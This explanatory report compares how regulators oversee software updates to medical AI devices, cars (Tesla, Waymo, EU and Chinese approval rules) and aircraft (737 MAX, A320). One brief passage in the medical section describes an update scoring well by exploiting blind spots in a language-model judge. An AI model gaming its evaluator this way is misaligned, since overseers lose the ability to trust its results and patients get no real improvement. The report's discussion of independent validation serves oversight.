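The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) says that a plan with several changes should include a table linking each change to its tests. That advice comes from a draft in which the FDA proposed similar plans for medical devices in general. Another firm, King & Spalding, says the FDA wants each plan to contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". The plan becomes part of the device's authorisation. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not give blanket permission to let a model keep learning by itself, to add new intended uses or to replace the model without restriction.

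A change outside the plan does not automatically need a submission. The manufacturer applies the ordinary test and may still make a small fix with only a memo. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for this decision. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that it does not specify how precisely a provider must define them.

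### From version 1 to version 2 of a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, reads chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors struggle to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. If the scan is inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which is risky. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, along with a plan for later changes. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe an update made under that plan.

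Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, IMVARIA added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined the results of the two. Without a lung capacity measurement, the software uses version 1. The company trained the new model on the same patients as the old one and tested it on 300 others, whose diagnoses specialists had already settled. Of these, 83 had the disease.

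The plan set the pass marks in advance. Version 2 had to detect more than 30 percent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly rule out more than 80 percent of patients without it (its specificity). The results also had to show, after allowing for chance, that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
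|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10. Both intervals include zero, so the results don't show whether version 2 is better. The two versions gave different results for only 10 of the 300 patients, and the percentages imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, each version detected only 11.8 percent of cases.

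Suppose IMVARIA retrains the software on scans from more hospitals to make version 3. The new version finds five patients whom version 1 missed, but misses nine whom version 1 found. Its sensitivity is 36.1 percent, less than five points below version 1. With only 83 patients, the true loss could plausibly be as large as 12 points, which exceeds the 10-point margin in the plan the FDA authorised, so version 3 fails. Under the FDA's guidance, the company should record the failure and not release the update, so version 2 stays in use. IMVARIA could not widen the margin to 15 points to let version 3 pass without making a new submission to the FDA.

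Other work has found that a version of Fibresolve can also predict which patients with scarring lung diseases will die. Selling the software for that purpose would give the device a new intended use, so IMVARIA would need a new submission however accurate the predictions were.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have followed IMVARIA's example. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025, and that 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had change plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. The two teams evidently selected devices differently.

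Dabek and colleagues could not identify what keeps companies from using change plans. One likely reason is that a company must know, before its product goes on sale, what it will want to change and how it will test the result. For a modest change, writing a memo is easier. Some companies would prefer to skip review, but the FDA has refused a petition for a 510(k) exemption for software that helps radiologists detect disease and pointed to change plans instead.

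Outsiders cannot always see what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues found that the information the FDA had made public lacked at least one of four recommended elements for 28 percent of the plans. Where they found a plan for notifying users, 70 percent of manufacturers intended to use the label or instructions, and 30 percent intended to write to users directly. A radiologist who does not reread the instructions may not notice that the software has changed.

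### What recalls show about timing and testing

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Of these recalls, 43.4 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and period of clearance. A single fault could count several times if it led to several recall entries. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

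*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker connection between recalls and clinical testing. Of the 903 devices studied, manufacturers had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent for devices with one, but much of this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other features. Where information about a clinical study was missing, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Hardware mattered far more, with devices that combined software and equipment having 4.45 times the recall rate of software alone.

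Recalls are also an imperfect measure of bad products, because a company that looks harder for faults will find more to correct. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53.2 percent of the devices but accounted for 91.8 percent of the recalls. The researchers suggest investors may push such companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also have more devices in use and more customers reporting problems.

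For decisions about updates, the causes of recalls are more informative than their number. Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls of AI devices and found that manufacturers blamed software design for 68 and changes to the software for only seven. The researchers nevertheless conclude that software changes contribute "substantially" to recalls, which is hard to reconcile with a share of about 4 percent. The true share may be higher, since manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the recalls and updates may have introduced some of the "design" faults. Nobody has counted how many updates these devices received, so we can't estimate p from these figures either.

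If most faults are present from the start, stricter review of updates will prevent few recalls, and slower review will prolong some. Lee and colleagues propose testing devices on patients before clearance, or granting clearances that lapse unless the company later supplies confirming data. A clearance that lapses would return the decision to the FDA on a known date, even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

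### Does a plan hand the decision to the manufacturer?

The manufacturer proposes the changes and the criteria for passing, tests each update on data it has gathered, decides whether the update has passed, and releases it without the FDA seeing the new version first. A company that has spent a year on an update has an interest in seeing it pass.

Defenders of plans reply that the FDA sets the limits beforehand. It can refuse a plan or insist on a stricter margin, and the company commits itself before it knows the results. The strength of this reply depends on what the company would have done without a plan. The plan removes a review if the company would have filed a new 510(k), but gives the FDA an added say if the company would have written a memo. A plan also makes an investigator's job easier, because checking whether a result fell within 10 points is simpler than arguing about what "significantly"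 means.

Fixed limits are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Fibresolve's 300 test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so a pass in 2026 is weak evidence of how the software performs with newer scanners or on the patients hospitals see today. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a worse version will pass by chance. A version that is truly 10 points worse has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test like IMVARIA's. If a company tried ten such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Reusing the same patients does not solve this, because developers gradually learn what works on those patients. The FDA asks companies to keep test data inaccessible to developers. Records of failed attempts also help if someone reads them.

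Software can also meet its pass mark without improving patients' health. Fibresolve's test compares the software's answers with a settled diagnosis, which is reasonable but does not measure patient outcomes. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests that very few devices have been tested that way.

The difficulty grows with software that writes free text, where developers increasingly use a second language model as a judge to grade the answers. If the judge has a blind spot, an update can score well by exploiting it. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises a device, but did not settle what evidence a manufacturer needs when a judge has selected the update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for validating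 such judges, and proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected this way before relying on the plan to release it.

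## Cars: software updates, recalls and type approval

No US federal agency approves vehicle software updates in advance, so American carmakers don't have to decide whether a change needs review before release, as medical device companies do with the FDA. The government usually intervenes later, if an update is found to have fixed or caused a dangerous fault. In Europe and China, an authority must approve some updates before any owner receives them.

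### Self-certification and the duty to report defects

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. An NHTSA spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the agency does not approve new vehicle systems before sale but investigates possible defects afterwards (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had certified the car itself, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own view that some standards do not apply to such a car.

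In the United States, a manufacturer does not have to recertify a car when it updates the software. It may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard requires, but no federal standard sets a minimum performance for automated steering. In 2018 a consumer magazine criticised the long stopping distance of Tesla's Model 3. Within days, and without needing regulatory approval, Tesla sent out new braking software that shortened the distance by about 19 feet.

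A manufacturer's main duty is to notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, that its vehicles have a safety defect, and then to repair them free of charge. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) applied this duty to remote updates, saying that any manufacturer whose update mitigates a defect that poses "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" must also file a recall notice.

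The test under this rule is how dangerous the old software was, however small the repair. A manufacturer may have to issue a recall to change one line of code, but may not have to report a complete redesign of the dashboard. The FDA's test for device software, by contrast, depends mainly on what the new version might do.

If a manufacturer denies a defect, NHTSA can order a recall only after an investigation, an initial decision and a chance for the company to respond. The company can then challenge the order in court. In 2023 the airbag supplier ARC refused a request to recall tens of millions of parts, and more than a year later the agency still had not issued a final order. The process is much slower than grounding an aircraft by directive. Most recalls are therefore formally voluntary, even when a company makes them because NHTSA pressed it to.

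### Tesla's emergency-light update

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents in which Tesla cars using Autopilot had come upon stationary emergency vehicles. Autopilot combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and the driver must supervise both. In late September, while the investigation was still open, Tesla sent some cars an update that helped them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall.

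NHTSA's letter of 12 October required Tesla to list the incidents that had prompted the update and assess whether the new software would have changed the outcome of the crashes under investigation. Tesla also had to say whether it would file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. It could be fined up to $22,992 a day if it did not answer by 1 November.

The dispute was over whether the update repaired a defect or improved a product that was already safe enough. If every improvement counted as proof of a defect, carmakers would have a reason to delay improvements. But if a company could call any repair an improvement, it could avoid the duty to report, and NHTSA might never learn of the danger. The agency's question about the earlier crashes was a sensible way to tell repairs from improvements, since an update that would have prevented those crashes looks like a repair.

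Tesla answered the agency's questions but did not recall its cars over the emergency-light update. It did file a recall later that October, after a faulty test version of its Full Self-Driving software caused false collision warnings in about 11,700 cars. Tesla had already withdrawn that version and sent out a corrected one. This case left little room for dispute because the update had broken something that used to work.

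### The recalls of 2023

Full Self-Driving Beta went further than Autopilot by steering through city streets, still under the driver's supervision. In January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla it was worried that cars using the software might drive straight on from a turn-only lane, roll through a stop sign, enter a junction on a yellow light without enough care, or respond too slowly to a change in the speed limit. The agency asked for a recall. Tesla disagreed with its analysis but in February recalled 362,758 cars, which it would fix by software download. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that calling such an update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong".

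The Autopilot investigation continued into 2024. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes by what happened.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Of which fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
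| The driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not fully engaged or irrelevant, or too little information | 377 | 15 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

Fourteen people died in the crashes in the first row. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. In most cases the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had still passed Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that could do so much, and called Tesla "an industry outlier".

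The counts don't measure how often cars crash while using Autopilot, because Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device goes off, which happens in about 18 percent of crashes known to the police. NHTSA relied instead on the details of individual crashes. Those details support its finding that drivers weren't watching the road, but they don't show whether drivers would have crashed less without Autopilot.

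From October to December 2023, Tesla and the regulator met several times to discuss a recall and what the repair should include. Tesla decided on 5 December to recall all 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer and filed the notice five working days later, on 12 December. In the filing, Tesla said it was acting to resolve the investigation while "not concurring with the agency's analysis". The repair made warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver's attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed these checks would lose access to Autosteer.

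Cars leaving the factory had the new software from 7 December, two days after Tesla's decision. The investigation had lasted almost 28 months before that decision. Delivering the software by download made the repair very quick, but it did not speed up the dispute over whether the cars had a defect.

### What a recall adds to a download

A recall has legal consequences that an ordinary update does not, even though Musk was right that most owners of a recalled Tesla need do nothing. The manufacturer must describe the defect, explain publicly when it learned of it, and write to owners. Dealers may not sell an affected new car until it has been repaired, and NHTSA can test the repair and demand a better one.

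Recalls do not have to delay repairs, because the manufacturer can send the download before it files the notice. In the inequality from the first section, T is zero. But a recall brings the company bad publicity and creates a document that injured customers may use against it in court. A manufacturer could therefore be reluctant to admit that an update was a repair, though it would also have to weigh the penalties for hiding a defect.

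Downloads also reach far more cars than dealers usually do. American owners often leave a quarter or more of recalled cars unrepaired. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the cars in Tesla's December 2023 recall, or 98.8 percent, had the new software by the end of 2025.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of repaired cars. It adds that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. The agency also ran tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered and found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

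The tests and the opt-in setting are better reasons to doubt the repair than the 20 crashes are. Those crashes occurred in the four and a half months after the recall, a rate of about four a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the three main types (the first three rows of the table), or about 18 a month. The repair may have helped, but many cars received it partway through the later period, and crash reports can arrive late.

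NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had sent further updates for related problems without including them in the recall, much the same question it had asked in October 2021. The agency appears not to have published a conclusion since.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, does not insist on a recall for every safety-related software update. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of Tesla's "actually smart summon", which moves a parked car towards its owner, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Cars had hit gates and parked vehicles, but nobody had reported an injury, and Tesla had improved the software by download. NHTSA said it could still act if necessary. In July it closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles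 over unexpected braking* (2026). In March it had moved a larger investigation, of Full Self-Driving in about 3.2 million cars, to the stage that typically comes before a recall.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo recalled its robotaxis in December 2025 because a software update had caused a fault. The cars were already programmed to keep out of the way of buses. According to the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, a software version released in August changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now register as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing and children might be crossing.

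| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the new version, which most cars receive in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus and then passes it, in what Waymo later identifies as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report of an incident in Atlanta |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such cases and find the cause |
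| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send a repair outside the normal schedule and begins to assess how dangerous the fault is |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair in all 3,067 cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files its report |

Waymo made the repair quickly and did not have to wait for officials. NHTSA knew less than the company throughout. On 24 November, a week after the last car had received the repair, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had made one (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

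The start of the five-day limit is debatable. Waymo's engineers understood the behaviour in October, but its safety board did not decide whether it was a safety defect until December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A company that needs weeks to make that judgement can reasonably say that it did not yet know of a defect. But the law also covers what the company should have known, and Waymo had already judged the fault urgent enough to repair outside its normal schedule.

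The recall also covered only the fault that Waymo described. The company linked 12 traffic citations to that fault, the earliest on 25 September. By 20 November, Austin's school district alone had counted 19 illegal passes since August. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported six in Atlanta since May, three months before Waymo released the software it blamed. Some of these cases probably had other causes.

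The incidents continued after the repair. Austin recorded its 20th on 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) and had 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). That makes five in about eight weeks, including the school holidays, compared with 19 in the first three months of the school year. The rate probably fell, but with so few cases it is hard to say by how much.

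In at least one of the later incidents, the software at first behaved correctly. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were on. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No" and the car drove past, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). No change to the prediction software could have prevented the worker's mistake. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, and officials in Austin attribute the vast majority of the thousands of such violations there to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet.

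NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into the recall repair covers 2,895 cars. Waymo told Reuters that its cars had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). If so, later improvements may have fixed what the recall repair did not, which would again raise the question of whether those improvements should have been part of a recall.

### Type approval and UN Regulation 156

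European countries, Japan and many others use type approval. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model, a national authority must approve it, usually after a testing organisation has checked it against dozens of regulations, such as those on braking, steering and lighting. In the European Union (EU), an ordinary approval from one member state is valid in all of them.

After a software download, an owner may be driving a different version of the car from the one the authority approved. UN Regulation 156 deals with this problem, and has applied in the EU to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

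The authority first checks how the manufacturer manages updates, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify which cars an update will reach, confirm that the update is compatible with the cars' other parts, and keep records. If a remote update fails partway, the car must return to its previous software version or to a safe state. The manufacturer must also tell the owner what the update does.

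The manufacturer then checks whether each update affects anything covered by an approval. Regulation 156 provides identification numbers for the software relevant to each regulation. The number for steering, which UN Regulation 79 covers, is R79SWIN.

Suppose a carmaker wants to send out two updates. The first changes the colours on the navigation map, which affects no approval, so the company records its reasoning and releases the update. The second makes the lane-keeping system steer more strongly, so the company has to take the change to the authority that approved the steering. The authority may accept it on the documents alone or ask for new tests, and it then extends the approval or requires a new one. The software gets a new R79SWIN, which an inspector can read from the car and compare with the approval. The company may release the second update only once the approval and the new R79SWIN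 are in place.

The authority approves changes to type-approved features, but the manufacturer decides which changes those are. A medical device company makes a similar decision when it writes a memo instead of filing with the FDA. The regular audit checks the company's method and may miss a single wrong classification. The identification number does not help either if the company never reports the change.

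Prior approval can also miss what software does. European authorities had approved Volkswagen diesel cars that, as the company admitted in 2015, could recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. But type approval gave Germany's authority firm control over the repair. The authority ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million of the cars and had to approve the new software for each group of models before the company could install it.

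### Tesla's supervised driving software in Europe

Tesla released Full Self-Driving Beta to a limited group of American customers in October 2020, but its successor reached ordinary Dutch drivers only in April 2026. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had examined the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads. Tesla also drove 1.6 million kilometres in Europe with the system active, according to electrive's *Tesla secures first European approval for ‘FSD (Supervised)’ driver assistance system* (2026). Drivers may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road, and sensors check that they do. After regulators raised concerns about the system's name, Tesla changed it to Tesla Assisted Driving.

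RDW granted the approval on 10 April, partly under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, and partly under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. An approval under Article 39 is provisional and at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other countries may recognise it individually while member states consider whether to allow it across the EU.

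By 19 November 2026, eleven other EU countries had recognised it, most recently Italy. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. The twelve countries now allowing the system have 28.6 percent, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4 percent, just short of both thresholds. The committee is due to discuss approval again on 15 December and may vote. A rejection would also void the national approvals, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).

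Much of the opposition concerns speeding. In July the French transport minister refused to allow the system because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was going faster. France has since permitted road tests by its own testing organisation. Sweden wants the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removes the option of setting it above the speed limit, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. Countries that allow the system answer that drivers are responsible for obeying the limit. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found that drivers using such systems often stopped paying attention, which gives some reason to doubt that answer.

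Tesla says its European customers had 4.1 times fewer accidents with the system on than when driving manually, over 100 million kilometres. No independent body has audited the figure. Drivers also choose when to turn the system on, and if they mostly do so on easy roads, the system would look safer than it is.

Sweden's demand shows how much power an authority has before it approves a product. European governments can withhold their votes until Tesla changes the speed setting, whereas NHTSA in the United States would have to argue that the setting is a safety defect. The drawback is that European drivers wait for the whole system, including any parts that would prevent accidents. Comparing American and European crash figures would not show which approach is safer because, as RDW points out, cars in the two markets run different software.

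### China's filing and approval rules

China also approves vehicles before sale and requires carmakers to notify the government before remote updates, including minor ones. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) introduced the filing system in 2022. In February 2025, MIIT and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which supervises recalls, tightened it with a joint notice on connected cars. The requirements depend on the update.

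| Update | Requirement |
|---|---|
| No effect on safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection | File with MIIT, then release |
| Affects one of these | File with test evidence, and amend the vehicle's approval first if its registered technical details change |
| Adds or changes automated driving that does not need constant supervision | Obtain MIIT's approval |
| Repairs a safety defect | File a recall plan with the market regulator |

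Because carmakers file every update, officials have a record of changes that an American carmaker could keep private. They could compare updates described as improvements with accident reports to check whether any of them actually fixed a defect. It is unclear whether they have enough staff to do this for the whole industry.

The pressure on carmakers grew after three people died in March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in control. In April, MIIT officials met carmakers and reportedly told them to update less often and to stop testing driver-assistance software on customers without approval. Fewer, better-tested updates should introduce fewer faults, but drivers may wait longer for repairs if companies save up changes for a larger release.

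A separate Chinese national standard, in force for new vehicle types since January 2026, sets technical requirements for updates similar to those in UN Regulation 156. China also uses the word "recall" for fixes delivered by download. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their motorway assistance might fail to recognise or warn of unusual hazards, and repaired them remotely.

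## Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320

Aviation authorities approve an airliner's design before it may carry passengers, much as European authorities do for cars. They can also ground every aircraft of that design within a day. But they depend heavily on the manufacturer, which knows the design best and often finds faults first.

Faulty flight-control software has led to two large groundings in recent years. In November 2025, airlines repaired nearly all of the about 6,000 affected Airbus A320-family aircraft in three days. The Boeing 737 MAX, grounded in 2019, stayed grounded for about 20 months until the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved its revised software and pilot training.

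### Type certificates and delegated approvals

The FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve aircraft designs by issuing type certificates. A manufacturer that develops a new model from an old one can ask for an amended certificate, so that the review concentrates on what has changed. Boeing did this with the MAX. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, and the FAA granted the amended certificate for its first version on 8 March 2017.

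An amended certificate lets the regulator avoid re-examining parts that have flown safely for decades. It also makes the regulator rely heavily on the manufacturer's account of the changes, because officials are unlikely to look closely at something the company presents as minor or familiar.

An airliner involves far more design decisions than officials could check, so authorities delegate some approvals to the manufacturer's own staff. In Europe, EASA approves a company's design organisation, whose authorised engineers can approve certain technical documents. Under this arrangement, Airbus approved its own repair instructions for the A320 in 2025. The FAA was willing to accept further Airbus instructions approved the same way, provided they carried an authorised signature.

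The case for delegation is that a company engineer understands the design better than most officials could and can approve a repair at once. The objection is that the engineer's employer loses money if the engineer refuses approval. A medical device company that classifies its own software changes has a similar conflict of interest, but the aviation engineer acts under an approval that the authority granted and can withdraw.

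### Airworthiness directives

When an authority finds an unsafe condition in an approved design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that lists the affected aircraft, the required work and the deadline. After the deadline, nobody may fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. A vehicle recall, by contrast, usually leaves the owner free to keep driving without the repair.

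Authorities normally publish a proposed directive and invite comments, but they can skip this step in an emergency. US law allows this if an agency finds "good cause", for example because waiting for comments would be against the public interest. The agency can collect comments afterwards and amend the directive.

A directive can require an inspection within a set number of months, or a new page in the flight manual, without grounding any aircraft. The authority therefore has to decide how long aircraft may keep flying with a known fault, which is a decision about T in the inequality from the first section.

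### The 737 MAX

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both aircraft had MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

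Boeing changed MCAS while it was developing the MAX. Such changes are hard for a regulator to handle because its officials may already have assessed an earlier version. They have no reason to reopen the assessment unless the company explains what changed.

Congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA in a 245-page report. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) summarises their findings as sweeping failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and significant errors in government oversight. According to JURIST, the five main factors in the report include production pressures, faulty design assumptions and what the investigators called a culture of concealment. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it represents only one party's investigators, though they criticised the FAA's oversight as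 well as Boeing.

After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive that gave pilots a procedure for dealing with the fault but did not require new software. The agency also estimated the risk of further accidents and let flights continue while Boeing prepared a fix, which was not ready when the second crash happened.

The daily harm h is very hard to estimate after a single accident. If crashes happen at random and at a steady rate, one crash is consistent with a true average of about 0.025 to 5.6 crashes over the same amount of flying (a 95% interval). The top of that range is more than 200 times the bottom, and an authority that waits for better statistics is waiting for another crash. Engineers can narrow the range by estimating how often the fault should occur and how often pilots should recover from it, but the second estimate depends on assumptions about how people behave in an emergency.

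After the second crash, one country after another grounded the MAX. Grounded aircraft could not crash, so h fell to zero, and a long review now meant lost money and flights instead of lost lives. Levin puts Boeing's losses alone at billions of dollars. But the FAA no longer had a safety reason to hurry, and it had strong reasons to avoid a second mistake.

European regulators imposed requirements beyond those in the FAA's approval before they let the MAX return. In 2020, Congress passed a law that changed how the FAA delegates approvals to manufacturers.

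### The A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. The crew diverted to Tampa, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the investigators' text on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes accident records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds.

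Airbus traced the problem to the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Some of these computers had recently received software version L104. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running this version. In the worst case, the aircraft's elevators (the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose) could move by themselves and strain the aircraft beyond its structural limits. Earlier versions did not have this weakness.

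| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The JetBlue aircraft pitches down |
| 28 November | Airbus sends airlines an alert, and EASA and the FAA issue emergency directives |
| 29 November, 23:59 UTC | EASA's directive takes effect |
| 1 December | Fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still need the repair |
| 5 January 2026 | The FAA publishes its directive as a formal rule and invites comments |
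| 16–30 April | EASA consults on a replacement directive |
| 8 July | EASA issues the replacement |

The alert, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Mechanics could load the old software into the existing computers on many aircraft, but had to replace the computers on others. Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft. It also warned that EASA would probably ground unrepaired aircraft, and expected the agency's directive that same day.

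Airbus signed the alert shortly after 5 p.m. Central European Time, so airlines had about 32 hours before the legal ban began. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) adopted Airbus's remedy and its deadline, which was before the next flight. It allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. EASA said it skipped the full consultation because its safety assessment had shown a need to publish immediately.

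The FAA's order mostly required airlines to comply with EASA's. Under an agreement between the two, the authority where an aircraft was designed notifies the other of unsafe conditions, and the FAA has a procedure for adopting foreign directives almost in full. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the order covered 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need the repair. It estimates labour for the repair at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for all 550. That total excludes the cost of cancelled flights and of parts, for which the agency had no figures.

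Most airlines coped well because they could do the work overnight. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to repair by the morning of 29 November. Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled around 90 flights. The Colombian airline Avianca, with 70 percent of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December. On 1 December Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed repair, so airlines had repaired more than 98 percent of those affected.

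Airbus found the fault, chose the remedy, wrote the instructions and approved their technical content, and EASA then made the remedy compulsory. It is hard to tell how far the agency checked Airbus's analysis independently, because the two had worked on the response together before either published anything. EASA's legal power still mattered a great deal, because Airbus could only ask airlines to stop flying their aircraft on a busy holiday weekend. Without a legal requirement, an airline that complied would have lost business to one that did not.

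### Going back to an old version

The A320 repair was quick mainly because the replacement software, L103+, already existed. The authorities had approved it, and airlines had flown with it. The chance p of a faulty update was therefore very low, and further review would have prevented little harm. Pilots needed no new training before they flew again.

The MAX could not be fixed in a weekend because it had no earlier version to go back to. MCAS had been part of the aircraft since it entered service, so flying without it would have meant flying an uncertified design. Boeing had to write new software and show that it worked. The FAA then had to review it, knowing that the first design had passed certification and gone on to contribute to two crashes. Officials also had to decide what training pilots needed.

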